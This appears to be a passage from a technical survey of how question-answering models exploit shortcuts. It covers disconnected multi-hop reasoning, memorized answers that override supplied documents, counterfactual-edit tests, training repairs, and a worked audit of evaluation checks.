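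Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained two models that scored each sentence separately and learned from answers alone, using marginal likelihood. The better one picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. One question asks which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office in. A model is meant to identify the company as the Oberoi Group first, but the sentence with the answer says that the group "is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", so it can be matched to the question without that step. A sentence counted as correct if it contained the answer, so the 57.2% may include some accidental matches.

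A model that saw only the question and a list of possible answers was right 59.7% of the time on WikiHop, a multiple-choice dataset. For example, one WikiHop question asks who employed a person called Navarro, and only one option is an organization. On a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA, the model without passages scored 68.0%, while two models that read the passages scored 68.8% and 70.0%. The wrong options in that version were random entities from the documents, which made guessing by type particularly easy.

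Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested whether models that could in principle join paragraphs were using shortcuts anyway. In 26 of the 50 bridge questions they sampled, a reader could find the answer by matching a few words from the question. They then added documents that made this matching ambiguous. One example asks where the singer Sachin Warrier's former employer has its headquarters. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, and the answer is Mumbai.

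1. Copy the paragraph that contains the answer, which says that Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Mumbai.
2. Replace the answer with a similar one, such as Delhi.
3. Replace the company's name with the title of an unrelated article, in this case "Valencia Street Circuit". The copy now offers a second headquarters but doesn't contradict the right answer, because Warrier didn't work there.
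4. Add another paragraph with the same new title, so that a model can't recognize the fake by a title that appears only once.

With four fake documents per answer paragraph, a standard model's exact match fell from 42.3 to 26.7. In 96.3% of the cases where its answer changed from right to wrong, the new answer included text from a fake document.

In this experiment, labels marking the supporting sentences helped the model resist the shortcut, though they didn't eliminate it. When the model also learned to predict HotpotQA's supporting sentences, its score on the altered documents rose from 26.7 to 34.0. Training on fake documents raised the score to 37.7 without the labels and 44.7 with them. The labels didn't help a version with a special component for working in two steps, which had already trained to find the bridge entity. With no fake documents in training, that version scored 34.7 without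 the sentence labels and 32.3 with them.

Harder distractors help less than they first appear to. Min and colleagues replaced HotpotQA's distractors with the paragraphs that most confused their single-paragraph model, and its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After they trained it on similar distractors, its F1 rose to 60.1, although it still read only one paragraph at a time.

### When one hop is a legitimate answer

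A natural reply is that a model does nothing wrong when it answers one of these questions from a single paragraph. If the paragraph supports the answer, the mistake was calling the question multi-hop. Jiang and Bansal give a clear example, a question about who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut. One document says that *The Babadook* was Kent's debut and names its producers, so no added document could make a second hop necessary without contradicting the facts.

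The reply holds for the redundant and one-hop questions in the table above, which make up 34% of the HotpotQA sample. Zhao and colleagues also found that many of DistDR's choices differed from the gold evidence only because one passage was enough to answer the question.

It doesn't cover the 35% with weak distractors. The bonobo paragraph never mentions the reserve, so it doesn't support the claim that the reserve's animal was once called the pygmy chimpanzee. The model gets the right answer only because the other paragraphs happen not to describe another candidate animal. A system that searches all of Wikipedia can't rely on this, because Wikipedia describes thousands of animals.

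Min and colleagues estimated how much this matters by giving their single-paragraph model 500 retrieved paragraphs plus the two gold ones. It scored 53.1, down from 67.1 with ten paragraphs. Without the added gold paragraphs it scored 39.1, because the word-matching search often missed them. Min and colleagues took the 53.1 as a sign that even 500 distractors are too few. Some of that score must also come from questions that one paragraph fully answers.

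### A test for disconnected reasoning

The single-paragraph models showed that shortcuts existed, but not how much a more capable model relied on them. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) devised a test for any model on any dataset with labeled supporting facts. They use the term "disconnected reasoning" for when a model reaches its output by simply combining what it gets from separate parts of the evidence.

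1. Split the supporting facts into two groups, so that each fact is in exactly one group and neither group is empty. In HotpotQA, each group is one gold paragraph.
2. Run the model twice on the same question, each time leaving out one of the groups. The distractors stay in.
3. Combine the two outputs mechanically. For the answer, keep whichever one the model gave with more confidence. For the evidence, take everything that the model marked in either run.
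4. Score the combined output in the usual way.

Let *C* be the full set of paragraphs, and let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the two groups. Suppose the model answers $a_1$ when it reads $C \setminus F_2$ (everything except $F_2$) and $a_2$ when it reads $C \setminus F_1$, with confidence scores $s(a_1)$ and $s(a_2)$. If the correct answer is *A*, the condition for disconnected reasoning is

$$\arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, a_2\}} s(a) = A$$

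For the bonobo question, the two runs might look like this:

| Paragraph left out | Answer | Confidence | Evidence marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | pygmy chimpanzee | 0.8 | Bonobo paragraph |
| Bonobo | Democratic Republic of the Congo | 0.2 | Reserve paragraph |
| Combined output | pygmy chimpanzee | | Both paragraphs |

The combined output is completely right, even though the model never saw the two paragraphs together. There are $2^{n-1} - 1$ ways to split *n* supporting facts into two groups, so three facts have three splits and four have seven. The test uses the model's score on its best split.

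To estimate how much of a model's score could come from disconnected reasoning, Trivedi and colleagues took the lower of its ordinary score and its combined score for each question, then averaged the results. They applied this to XLNet, a 2019 language model, after training it on HotpotQA. Its answer F1 was 71.9, and disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 of those points. An older and much simpler model had about as many points that disconnected reasoning could not account for. On a score that covered both the answer and the supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead of the older model, but only 3 of those points required joining the facts.

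XLNet had trained on HotpotQA's labels for supporting paragraphs and sentences. The labels mark which paragraphs matter but don't force the model to use one to find the other. When the researchers trained XLNet on the split inputs, it never saw both supporting paragraphs at once, yet it identified them with an F1 of 91.2.

The test shows that a model can succeed without the link, but not that the model ignored the link when it had all the paragraphs. Those successes also include answers that one paragraph fully supports. A model that already knows the Lomako reserve protects bonobos could connect the facts properly without the reserve paragraph, and Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test would penalize it unfairly.

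### Asking whether the evidence is complete

A model that never connects the facts should fail to detect when one of them is missing. Trivedi and colleagues used this to make HotpotQA harder to answer through shortcuts. They turned each question into three inputs. Two each lack one of the gold paragraphs, and the model should label their contexts insufficient. The third contains both gold paragraphs but lacks one distractor, so that all three inputs have the same number of paragraphs. The model gets credit for its answer only if it labels all three contexts correctly, so a model that labels every context sufficient gets no credit.

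They then trained XLNet specifically to use disconnected reasoning, and it scored 59.8 F1 on the original answers and 40.7 on the new version. Disconnected reasoning can still work on the new version because a model can check separately for a paragraph about Lomako and a paragraph with a former name, and label the context sufficient if it finds both.

Deleting a paragraph also leaves traces unrelated to reasoning. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCheck*, gave a simple classifier only surface features of MuSiQue's passages, such as their length and the words they shared with the question. The classifier could tell complete sets of passages from sets missing one hop's paragraph about 92% of the time. Trivedi and colleagues had balanced the number of paragraphs but not the word overlap, so models may have used that overlap too.

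An alternative is to keep every paragraph and break the chain by changing a name, for example turning "bonobo" into "okapi" in the second paragraph only. This lowered the classifier's score to 57%, not far above chance. But Han and colleagues found that such edits make the text slightly unnatural. On HotpotQA, a language model that rated the probability of each passage separately, without seeing the chain, picked out the unedited set in 99.7% of pairs. Researchers should therefore compare a high score on a test of sufficient evidence with baselines like these before treating it as evidence of multi-hop reasoning.

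### Training a model to need both facts

Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, tried to reduce disconnected reasoning through training. They treat a model's output as the sum of three effects, which come from one paragraph alone, from the remaining paragraphs alone, and from all of them together. Only the last is multi-hop reasoning. For each paragraph of a training question, the same model processes three inputs:

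- the paragraph with unrelated paragraphs from other questions in place of the rest,
- a corrupted version of the paragraph, with some words replaced at random, alongside the real remaining paragraphs,
- the original paragraphs, unchanged.

The training program adds the three outputs, subtracts a learned constant, and trains the model so that the result matches the labels. The outputs for the altered inputs are meant to account for whatever a shortcut can explain, so that the output for the original paragraphs can capture the rest. At test time, the system uses only the output for the original paragraphs, minus the constant.

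The table gives F1 scores for four models before and after the change. DFGN and HGN connect paragraphs through a graph. The last two columns give the scores the models can get through disconnected reasoning, so lower is better there.

| Model | Ordinary answer score | Answer, disconnected | Supporting sentences, disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2 → 74.0 | 47.5 → 45.5 | 64.1 → 54.6 |
| XLNet | 76.2 → 75.9 | 50.3 → 49.8 | 64.8 → 63.6 |
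| DFGN | 71.7 → 73.3 | 44.5 → 48.3 | 64.0 → 61.6 |
| HGN | 73.3 → 70.9 | 47.0 → 41.1 | 59.0 → 58.1 |

The effect on answers is small and not consistent. For DFGN the disconnected score went up, and HGN's larger improvement came with a lower ordinary score. The clearest gain is in how BERT identifies supporting sentences. The method needs labels for those sentences, so it isn't available under answer-only supervision. (Huang and colleagues' coverage reward with dependencies, which also needs evidence labels, aims at a similar gap in search agents.)

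### How MuSiQue was built to resist shortcuts

The four researchers who designed the 2020 test later built MuSiQue, in which they tried to remove the shortcuts from the questions themselves. In their reasoning, a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, so it completes *k* hops with probability $p^k$, and it can guess the last hop without the earlier ones with probability *r*. If *p* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.7, joining the facts works better on two-hop questions (0.81 compared with 0.7), but guessing works better on four-hop questions (0.7 compared with 0.66). Adding hops can therefore give the shortcut an advantage unless the builder also lowers *r*.

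Trivedi and colleagues required that a strong model fail on each hop of a good question if it doesn't know the answer to the previous hop, and also if it has no paragraphs to read. One of their questions, which asks who succeeded the first president of Namibia, joins "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba).

1. Collect single-hop questions from five existing datasets, and discard those that none of five trained models could answer, since their labels are probably wrong.
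2. Find pairs in which the answer to one question is a named entity in the other.
3. Test the first question without any paragraphs, and discard the pair if models can usually answer it.
4. Delete the linking name from the second question, leaving "Who succeeded ___?", and supply the gold paragraph with nine distractors. Discard the pair if models can still find the answer and its paragraph. Only 26.5% of second questions passed this filter.
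5. Join the surviving pairs into questions of two to four hops.
6. Split the data so that no single-hop question, answer or paragraph from the training set appears in the test set.
7. Give each question 20 paragraphs, with distractors taken from the gold paragraphs of other questions. Crowd workers then write the final wording.

The next table compares the result with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. All the models trained on about 20,000 questions, and the figures are answer F1.

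| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that reads only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

MuSiQue is clearly harder to answer with shortcuts, but 37.8 is still a large share of the 47.3 that the same type of model scored with all the paragraphs. The filters' results also depended on the models used to apply them. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the filter in step 4 on the finished validation set with better-trained models, 21% of the second questions failed it.

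Both the filters and the split made shortcuts less effective. Without steps 3 and 4, the one-paragraph model's score rose from 32.0 to 59.2. With an ordinary random split in place of step 6, it rose to 85.1, and a model that never saw the question scored 69.5. When a dataset reuses the same facts in many questions, memorizing the training answers can look just like reasoning.

A stricter version of MuSiQue pairs every question with an unanswerable copy, made by removing every paragraph that contains the answer to one of the hops. A model's answer counts only if the model correctly judges whether each version can be answered. The one-paragraph model's test score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best multi-hop model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

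### Do current language models join the facts?

The models in those studies are small and old. Newer language models write out their reasoning, which researchers can also inspect. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) had annotators classify 1,080 responses from six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The annotators compared the number of documents the written reasoning drew on with the number the question was supposed to need. An early version of the scheme had a category for shortcuts, where the model reached the right answer in too few hops, all of them correct. The final version groups responses with too few hops together, whether or not the answer is right.

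The models took too many hops more often than too few, and their correct answers came mostly from complete chains. However, Claude sometimes skipped a hop on comparison questions and still answered correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 did much better on MuSiQue in its answers than in its reasoning.

However, a model's written reasoning can include facts it didn't need to reach its answer. A model given both bonobo paragraphs may well mention both, even if it would have given the same answer with only one. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max needed the evidence for every hop. They took the questions that each model answered correctly, removed the evidence for one hop at a time, and measured how often the answer became wrong. A two-hop question counts as one half if the model still answers correctly after only one of the two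 deletions.

| Dataset | Accuracy, all evidence | Accuracy, one hop removed | Removals that broke a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 88.6% | 74.5% | 17.0% |
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 65.4% | 27.4% |

Removing unrelated text of similar length made almost no difference, so the missing evidence mattered when an answer changed. But even on MuSiQue, the models still answered correctly after nearly three-quarters of the evidence removals. They might have found the answer through the remaining hops, found the missing fact elsewhere in the text, or remembered it. This measure doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. MuSiQue's filters accounted only for what models in 2021 could remember, and current models know far more.

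Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions, replacing the real people and places with invented ones and adding complete chains of facts that lead to wrong answers. In their example, the manuscript by Evan Hale's son is at Harbor Museum, while one by Hale's nephew is at West Museum. A model can no longer find the answer just by looking for a museum, or even for a manuscript in a museum, because only the family relationship distinguishes the two manuscripts. *Omanic* (2026) has human annotators check for similar shortcuts by trying to answer each question from its final part or from general knowledge.

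On the rebuilt questions, removing evidence made a correct answer wrong in 94.4% of cases, up from 27.4%. With all the evidence, the three models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the questions correctly, so they could join the facts when they had to. About two-thirds of their wrong answers were the endpoint of a competing chain. The invented names also stopped the models from recalling the answers, so the competing chains may not explain the whole increase.

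## How can a model answer correctly from memory and ignore the documents?

The multi-hop shortcuts in the previous section still use something in the passages, but a model that memorized the answer during training may not need the passages at all. Language models train on Wikipedia and other widely copied text, and most benchmark questions are about facts from the same sources. The answer in a model's memory therefore usually matches the one in the documents, so accuracy can't show which of the two the model used.

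Current models can answer many benchmark questions from memory. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams without any documents. GPT-5.6 answered 912 correctly, and the seven commercial models they tested averaged 878. Models can even answer some questions written to require long web searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that the search agent MiniMax M2.5, with all its tools removed, solved 44.5% of the BrowseComp benchmark in at least one of four attempts. When the questions depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2% without tools. With search, models scored 25 to 40 points lower on these questions than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about as much effort for both sets.

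### Making memory and document disagree

Researchers usually test whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the document by editing the document so that it supports a different answer. The standard version of this test comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). One of its questions asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the original passage says that it declared war on Germany. A program replaces "Germany" in the passage with "Taiwan", another place name from the dataset, but the model still answers "Germany".

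They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. If $p_o$ is the share for which it then keeps the original answer and $p_s$ the share for which it switches to the substitute, the memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

A model that keeps the old answer 20% of the time, switches 50% of the time and says something else the other 30% has a ratio of 20/(20 + 50), or 29%. In one case of the third kind, a model answered "the oiled bird" after an edit to the passage changed the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" to "Chile".

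The ratio depended heavily on whether the model had seen the answer during fine-tuning. For a reader trained on Natural Questions, it was 29.5% on the training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers also appeared in the training set, but only 1.5% on new questions with new answers. Much of what the reader remembered in this experiment therefore came from the question-answer pairs used in fine-tuning. The ratio also rose with model size. On questions with answers from the training set, it went from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

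Poor retrieval during training made the problem worse, because the answer label then rewards memory or guessing. Readers kept the original answer more often when trained on lower-ranked passages and less often when trained on gold passages. Answer-only training is more prone to this problem because it has no gold passages. A reader that could only copy spans from the passage rarely kept the original answer, but it still gave some third answer at least 15% of the time.

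Longpre and colleagues then added substituted passages to the training data. The ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, and exact match on unedited questions with new answers rose from 32.9 to 40.0. However, the test edits were of the same kind as the training edits, so the model may partly have learned to handle that kind of edit.

The amount and quality of conflicting evidence also matter. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, a 2022 follow-up, tested a reader that received many passages at once. In one test on Natural Questions, the reader still gave the original answer to 45.5% of questions when half the passages contained the substitute answer, but to none when all of them did. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a later experiment in which models followed fluently written false evidence 96% of the time, and attributes the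 contrast with Longpre and colleagues' results to the quality of the evidence. Swapping one name can leave a passage clumsy or absurd, and Longpre and colleagues' own graders found the expected answer in only 82% of the substituted passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) found that a model is more likely to keep a wrong memorized answer if that answer also appears somewhere in the document. For example, a model that has wrongly memorized that Alabama has six districts might still answer "six" because the page mentions six of something else.

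### Editing scientific papers

Xu and colleagues, whose proof about training with one document per question appeared earlier, also measured what training does to real models. They used questions about scientific papers from two datasets, QASPER (5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing) and PeerQA (579 questions from peer reviews of 208 papers). The model received the whole paper or, if that was too long, a selection that always included the marked evidence, so retrieval failures can't explain the results.

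They made each edited paper in several steps.

1. Start from the marked evidence and add any sentences that depend on it.
2. Change the fact that determines the answer, keeping its type. For example, a drop of 4.2 points becomes 0.4, or "improves calibration" becomes "worsens calibration".
3. Update the dependent sentences and leave the rest of the paper alone.
4. Check by program that the answer has changed, that nothing still supports the old one and that the edit hasn't introduced a contradiction.
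5. Have a person review every test pair before any model sees it, without knowing how the models were trained.

Counterfactual accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly from the edited paper. The bypass rate covers only questions that the model answered correctly from the original paper, and measures how often it keeps that answer after the edit:

$$\text{bypass rate} = \Pr\left[\hat{a}(q, D^{\text{cf}}) = a^{\text{orig}} \;\middle|\; \hat{a}(q, D^{\text{orig}}) = a^{\text{orig}}\right]$$

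Here $\hat{a}$ is the model's answer, $a^{\text{orig}}$ is the original correct answer, and $D^{\text{orig}}$ and $D^{\text{cf}}$ are the two versions of the paper. One measure can change without the other, because a model may stop giving the original answer and still get the new one wrong.

### Answer-only training was not the worst case

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in three ways. The first, answer-only fine-tuning, used just the correct answers. The second trained it to imitate reasoning written by a larger model, the teacher, using only examples that reached the right answer. In the third, on-policy distillation, Qwen3-4B was the student and wrote its own response. At each word, the teacher was given the same paper and the student's text so far, and training moved the student's probabilities for the next word toward the teacher's.

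The results below are percentages for QASPER. The last column shows how often the model correctly declined to answer after the evidence was deleted.

| Training | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Bypass rate | Declined without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 22.0 |
| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 19.2 |
| Teacher's reasoning | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 16.0 |
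| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 14.4 |

Answer-only training increased bypass, but less than the two methods with a much more detailed training signal. Their larger accuracy gains don't fully explain the difference. For each point of original accuracy gained, bypass rose by 3.0 points with answers only, 4.0 with the teacher's reasoning and 4.6 with distillation. Some of the answer-only changes are small enough that chance could account for them. Xu and colleagues give a confidence interval only for distillation, where the change in counterfactual accuracy was 8.7 points worse than the change in original accuracy (95% interval 5.1 to 12.4).

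Each model's bypass rate covers a different set of questions, so we can multiply each rate by the model's original accuracy to get a comparable share of all questions. The untrained model kept its originally correct answer after the edit on about 9.8% of all questions, the answer-only model on 11.9% and the distilled model on 18.8%. The distilled model got 60.8% of the edited questions wrong, so most of its errors were of other kinds.

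It is only partly clear why distillation did so much worse. A teacher that isn't given the location of the evidence seems to provide a poor training signal for using it. When Xu and colleagues identified the evidence paragraphs for the teacher but not the student, the student's bypass rate fell from 35.8% to 22.8%. When they identified the exact span that determined the answer, again only for the teacher, bypass fell to 14.8%, counterfactual accuracy rose to 52.6% and original accuracy rose to 60.6%.

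That 14.8% is below the untrained model's rate, even though the student still trained on only one version of each paper. Training with one document per question allows a memory shortcut, as proved earlier, but doesn't force a model to learn it. However, the improvement required evidence labels.

### Stronger memories, more bypass

If memory causes the bypass, the bypass should be more common on questions where the model already favored the original answer. Xu and colleagues measured this preference before training, without showing the model a paper, and sorted the questions into quarters by how strong it was.

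| Prior preference for the original answer | Bypass, untrained | Bypass, distilled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter | 12% | 17% | 5 |
| Second | 16% | 24% | 8 |
| Third | 21% | 34% | 13 |
| Strongest quarter | 29% | 49% | 20 |

The steady rise fits the explanation well but doesn't prove it, because the quarters contain different questions, and those with predictable answers may differ in other ways. Deleting the evidence also made the distilled model more likely to answer anyway, while rewording it without changing its meaning preserved nearly all of the accuracy gain. Together these results suggest that training made the model less dependent on the critical evidence, rather than more sensitive to edits in general.

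*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in instruction fine-tuning, where a model's reliance on the supplied text first rises and then falls. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) attributes the effect to training examples whose answers the model already knows, which strengthen the existing memory. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that these examples differ from model to model. The same Alabama question could train a small model to use the documents but fail to train a larger one that already knows the number.

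### Training on paired documents

Xu and colleagues' repair trains the student on both versions of each paper. It adds a penalty to distillation that compares the two candidate answers. Let $s(a \mid D)$ be the model's average log-probability per token for answer *a* after reading document *D*. For an original document $D^0$ that supports $a^0$ and an edited one $D^1$ that supports $a^1$, the penalty is

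$$L_{\text{pair}} = \left[m - s(a^0 \mid D^0) + s(a^1 \mid D^0)\right]_+ + \left[m - s(a^1 \mid D^1) + s(a^0 \mid D^1)\right]_+$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero and the margin *m* is 0.2. The penalty disappears only if each document makes its own answer score at least 0.2 higher than the other one. If the model ignores the documents, "seven" leads "six" by the same amount in both cases, and the two terms add up to at least 0.4 whatever that amount is.

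The next table separates the effect of the edited papers from that of the penalty.

| Training | Papers | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Original | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 |
| Answers only | Both versions | 50.5 | 42.0 | 25.3 |
| Distillation | Original | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| Distillation | Both versions | 52.1 | 38.5 | 27.2 |
| Distillation with penalty | Both versions | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 |

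Adding the edited papers to distillation made the student keep fewer old answers but didn't help it find the new ones. Adding the penalty did, and the full method recovered about two-thirds of the counterfactual accuracy that distillation had lost. Across both datasets and two sizes of student, it recovered 54% to 66% of that loss and kept 80% to 85% of distillation's accuracy gain. Original accuracy was half a point lower than with ordinary distillation, but the larger drawback is probably that every training pair needs marked evidence and a validated edit.

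The repair is incomplete, as the student still had more bypass and lower counterfactual accuracy than before any training. With answer-only training, the model trained on both versions of the papers did slightly worse on both evidence measures than the one trained on the originals alone. This is harder to explain, because pairing should in theory discourage a model from ignoring the document, and Xu and colleagues don't discuss it. Their results support pairing as a partial repair for distillation, but not as an improvement to answer-only training.

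### Familiar text is also easier to read

A model's memory can raise its accuracy even without supplying the answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects with invented ones, while keeping the structure of the text and the reasoning each question required. All nine models did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

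But the real-world answer made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of wrong answers to these reasoning questions, depending on the model. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that copying a remembered answer isn't the main cause of the drop. This doesn't conflict with the bypass results, because a question about an invented space program is unlikely to make a model recall Apollo. In a variation that replaced only some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half had changed and then partly recovered. This fits the idea that the conflict between memory and text is worst when the text is still recognizable.

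### When a document replaces a correct answer

A model can also make the opposite mistake and give up a correct answer because a document is wrong. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the misleading rate. They took the questions that a model answered correctly without documents, edited a passage to support a specific false answer, and counted how often the model adopted it. In one case, a model changed its correct answer, *Tomb Raider*, to *Uncharted* after reading an edited passage.

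They compared two instructions. Under the strict one, the model was to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, even if they appeared mistaken. Under the soft one, it was to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts. These are the average misleading rates on TriviaQA.

| Systems | Soft instruction | Strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial models | 9.8% | 21.9% |
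| Four open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) | 24.5% | 37.0% |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement | 37.6% | 48.0% |

Averaged over all 15 systems, the strict instruction raised the rate by 10.9 to 13.5 points on the three main datasets. It hardly changed average accuracy with unedited TriviaQA passages. Some of the edits were flawed, but human reviewers approved 88.1% of a sample of 1,000, and the gap was slightly larger on those.

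The search agents were the most easily misled, which may be surprising because outcome rewards can reinforce correct guesses. Perhaps learning to search also taught them to accept what they found. The comparison can't establish this, because the agents differ from the other systems in more than their training, and they received fixed passages instead of searching themselves.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a strict instruction helps models correct their own mistakes, using 500 questions and two open models of about 8 billion parameters. On questions the models had originally got wrong, true passages led them to the right answer about 70% of the time under either instruction, with no clear gain from the strict one. The strict instruction also made the models switch from correct answers to false ones more often, by 14.0 and 9.7 points.

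Even accurate documents can displace a correct answer. *LiveBrowseComp* also describes a test in which agents could search a collection with all the supporting documents removed. Six models averaged 26.1% with no search tool and 6.2% when they could search this collection. The paper attributes the drop to fruitless searches pulling agents away from answers they know. However, an agent that declined to answer because it had found no support would also score zero, and for many uses declining would be the right decision.

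### When is reliance on memory a fault?

If a model remembers the right answer but reads an edited document, following the document counts as a success in Xu and colleagues' test and a failure in Zhou and colleagues'. Neither score shows which behavior is better in general, because that depends on what the user asked for and which source is more likely to be right.

Xu and colleagues told the model to use only the supplied paper and to decline if the evidence was missing. Under those instructions, keeping the old answer is an error even if the edited result is false in the real world. The same applies when a user asks for a summary of a contract or for what a particular study found. *Task Matters* found that methods that make models rely more on supplied text improve performance on tasks of this kind but reduce it on tasks that need the model's own knowledge.

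When the user wants to know what is true, the relative reliability of the two sources matters. Suppose memory is right with probability *m* and the document with probability *d*, their errors are independent, and they disagree. The odds that the document is the one that is right are then

$$\frac{d\,(1-m)}{m\,(1-d)}$$

With *m* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.95, the document is almost five times as likely to be right as the model's memory. With *m* = 0.99 and the same document, memory is about five times as likely to be right. A model should therefore accept a recent page saying that Alabama has lost a seat, since its memory may be out of date, but it has good reason to reject a passage in which the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. In their most absurd edits, Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date with a name or other text. One reader still gave the original answer at least 83%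 of the time on familiar questions, which they suggest may give some protection against planted misinformation.

In practice, the best response to a conflict may be to report it, for example by saying that the document gives six districts but the earlier figure was seven. These tests give no credit for that, because Zhou and colleagues asked for a single short answer, and Xu and colleagues marked a response wrong if it gave both answers without choosing between them.

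## Which checks detect a shortcut, and what does each one show?

Accuracy alone can't reveal a shortcut, so researchers change the model's input, or examine what it retrieved and wrote, and look for results that a shortcut would produce. Each of these results can also have another cause.

| Check | What changes | Result that suggests a shortcut | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book run | Remove all documents | The answer is still correct | The model knows the fact but does read the document when it has one, or it made a lucky guess |
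| Single-passage run | Supply only one of the passages a multi-hop question should need | The answer is still correct | That passage supports the answer by itself |
| Evidence deletion | Remove the gold evidence and keep the other passages | The model gives the same answer | Another passage also supports it |
| Irrelevant insertion | Add passages that have no bearing on the question | The answer changes | The input has become too long for the model to handle well |
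| Paraphrase | Reword the evidence but keep its meaning | The answer changes | The rewording altered the meaning, or the scoring program missed a correct answer in new words |
| Answer-changing edit | Make the evidence support a different answer | The model keeps the old answer | The old answer is still supported elsewhere in the text, or the model overlooked the edit |
| Evidence recall beside answer-string recall | Nothing | Retrieved passages often contain the answer string but not the gold evidence | Unmarked passages support the answer |
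| Citation support | Nothing | The answer is correct but the cited passage doesn't support it | The model used the right passage and cited the wrong one |
| Inspection of reasoning steps | Nothing | A correct answer follows an unsupported step | The answer didn't depend on that step, or the judge was wrong |

Answer-string recall is the share of questions for which a retrieved passage contains the answer. Evidence recall here is the share of questions for which the system retrieved all the gold evidence. The food-tax passage raises answer-string recall but not evidence recall.

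Most of these checks test the reader. Retrievers need paired tests like those described earlier, which compare the retriever's scores for two passages. The disconnected-reasoning test is a more thorough version of the single-passage run.

### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A team tests its system on 1,000 multi-hop questions with gold evidence, and the system answers 620 correctly. The team then runs the same questions closed-book and sorts the correct answers.

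| Correct answers | Questions |
|---|---|
| Complete gold evidence retrieved | 400 |
| Gold evidence incomplete, also correct closed-book | 170 |
| Gold evidence incomplete, wrong closed-book | 50 |

Memory is the most likely source of the 170 answers, but the closed-book run doesn't prove it, because the model may also have read a supporting passage that the annotators hadn't marked. The 50 answers are harder to explain. The model failed on those questions without documents, so something in the retrieved text probably helped. That could have been unmarked evidence or a partial shortcut, such as finding one of the two facts and then choosing the only currency mentioned in the passages.

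Annotators miss valid evidence often enough that a mismatch with the gold set doesn't prove a shortcut. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed correct answers for which a search agent had named different evidence from the gold set, taking 120 from each of four training methods on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Between 9% and 27.5% had a complete chain of support that the annotators had missed, depending on the method and dataset. In the earlier check of DistDR's training chains, about two-thirds of the mismatches were adequate. The team should therefore read a sample of the 220 before calling them shortcuts.

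For the 400 questions with complete evidence, the team edits the passages so that they support a different answer. The system keeps its old answer on 80, gives the new answer on 280 and says something else on 40. The bypass rate is 80/400, or 20%, and its 95% interval is

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{400}}$$

or about 16% to 24%. The audit has shown the answer following the evidence on 280 questions, which is 28% of the test set, although accuracy was 62%. Some of the other correct answers may also have come from evidence, but these checks can't confirm it.

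The interval allows for chance in which questions the team sampled, but not for bad edits. People who reviewed edits by Zhou and colleagues found flaws in 11.9% of them, including 5.4% that didn't support the new answer and 2.9% that still gave away the old one. At that rate, about 48 of the team's 400 edits would be flawed. In the worst case, those 48 would account for more than half of the 80 kept answers, so a person needs to check the edits.

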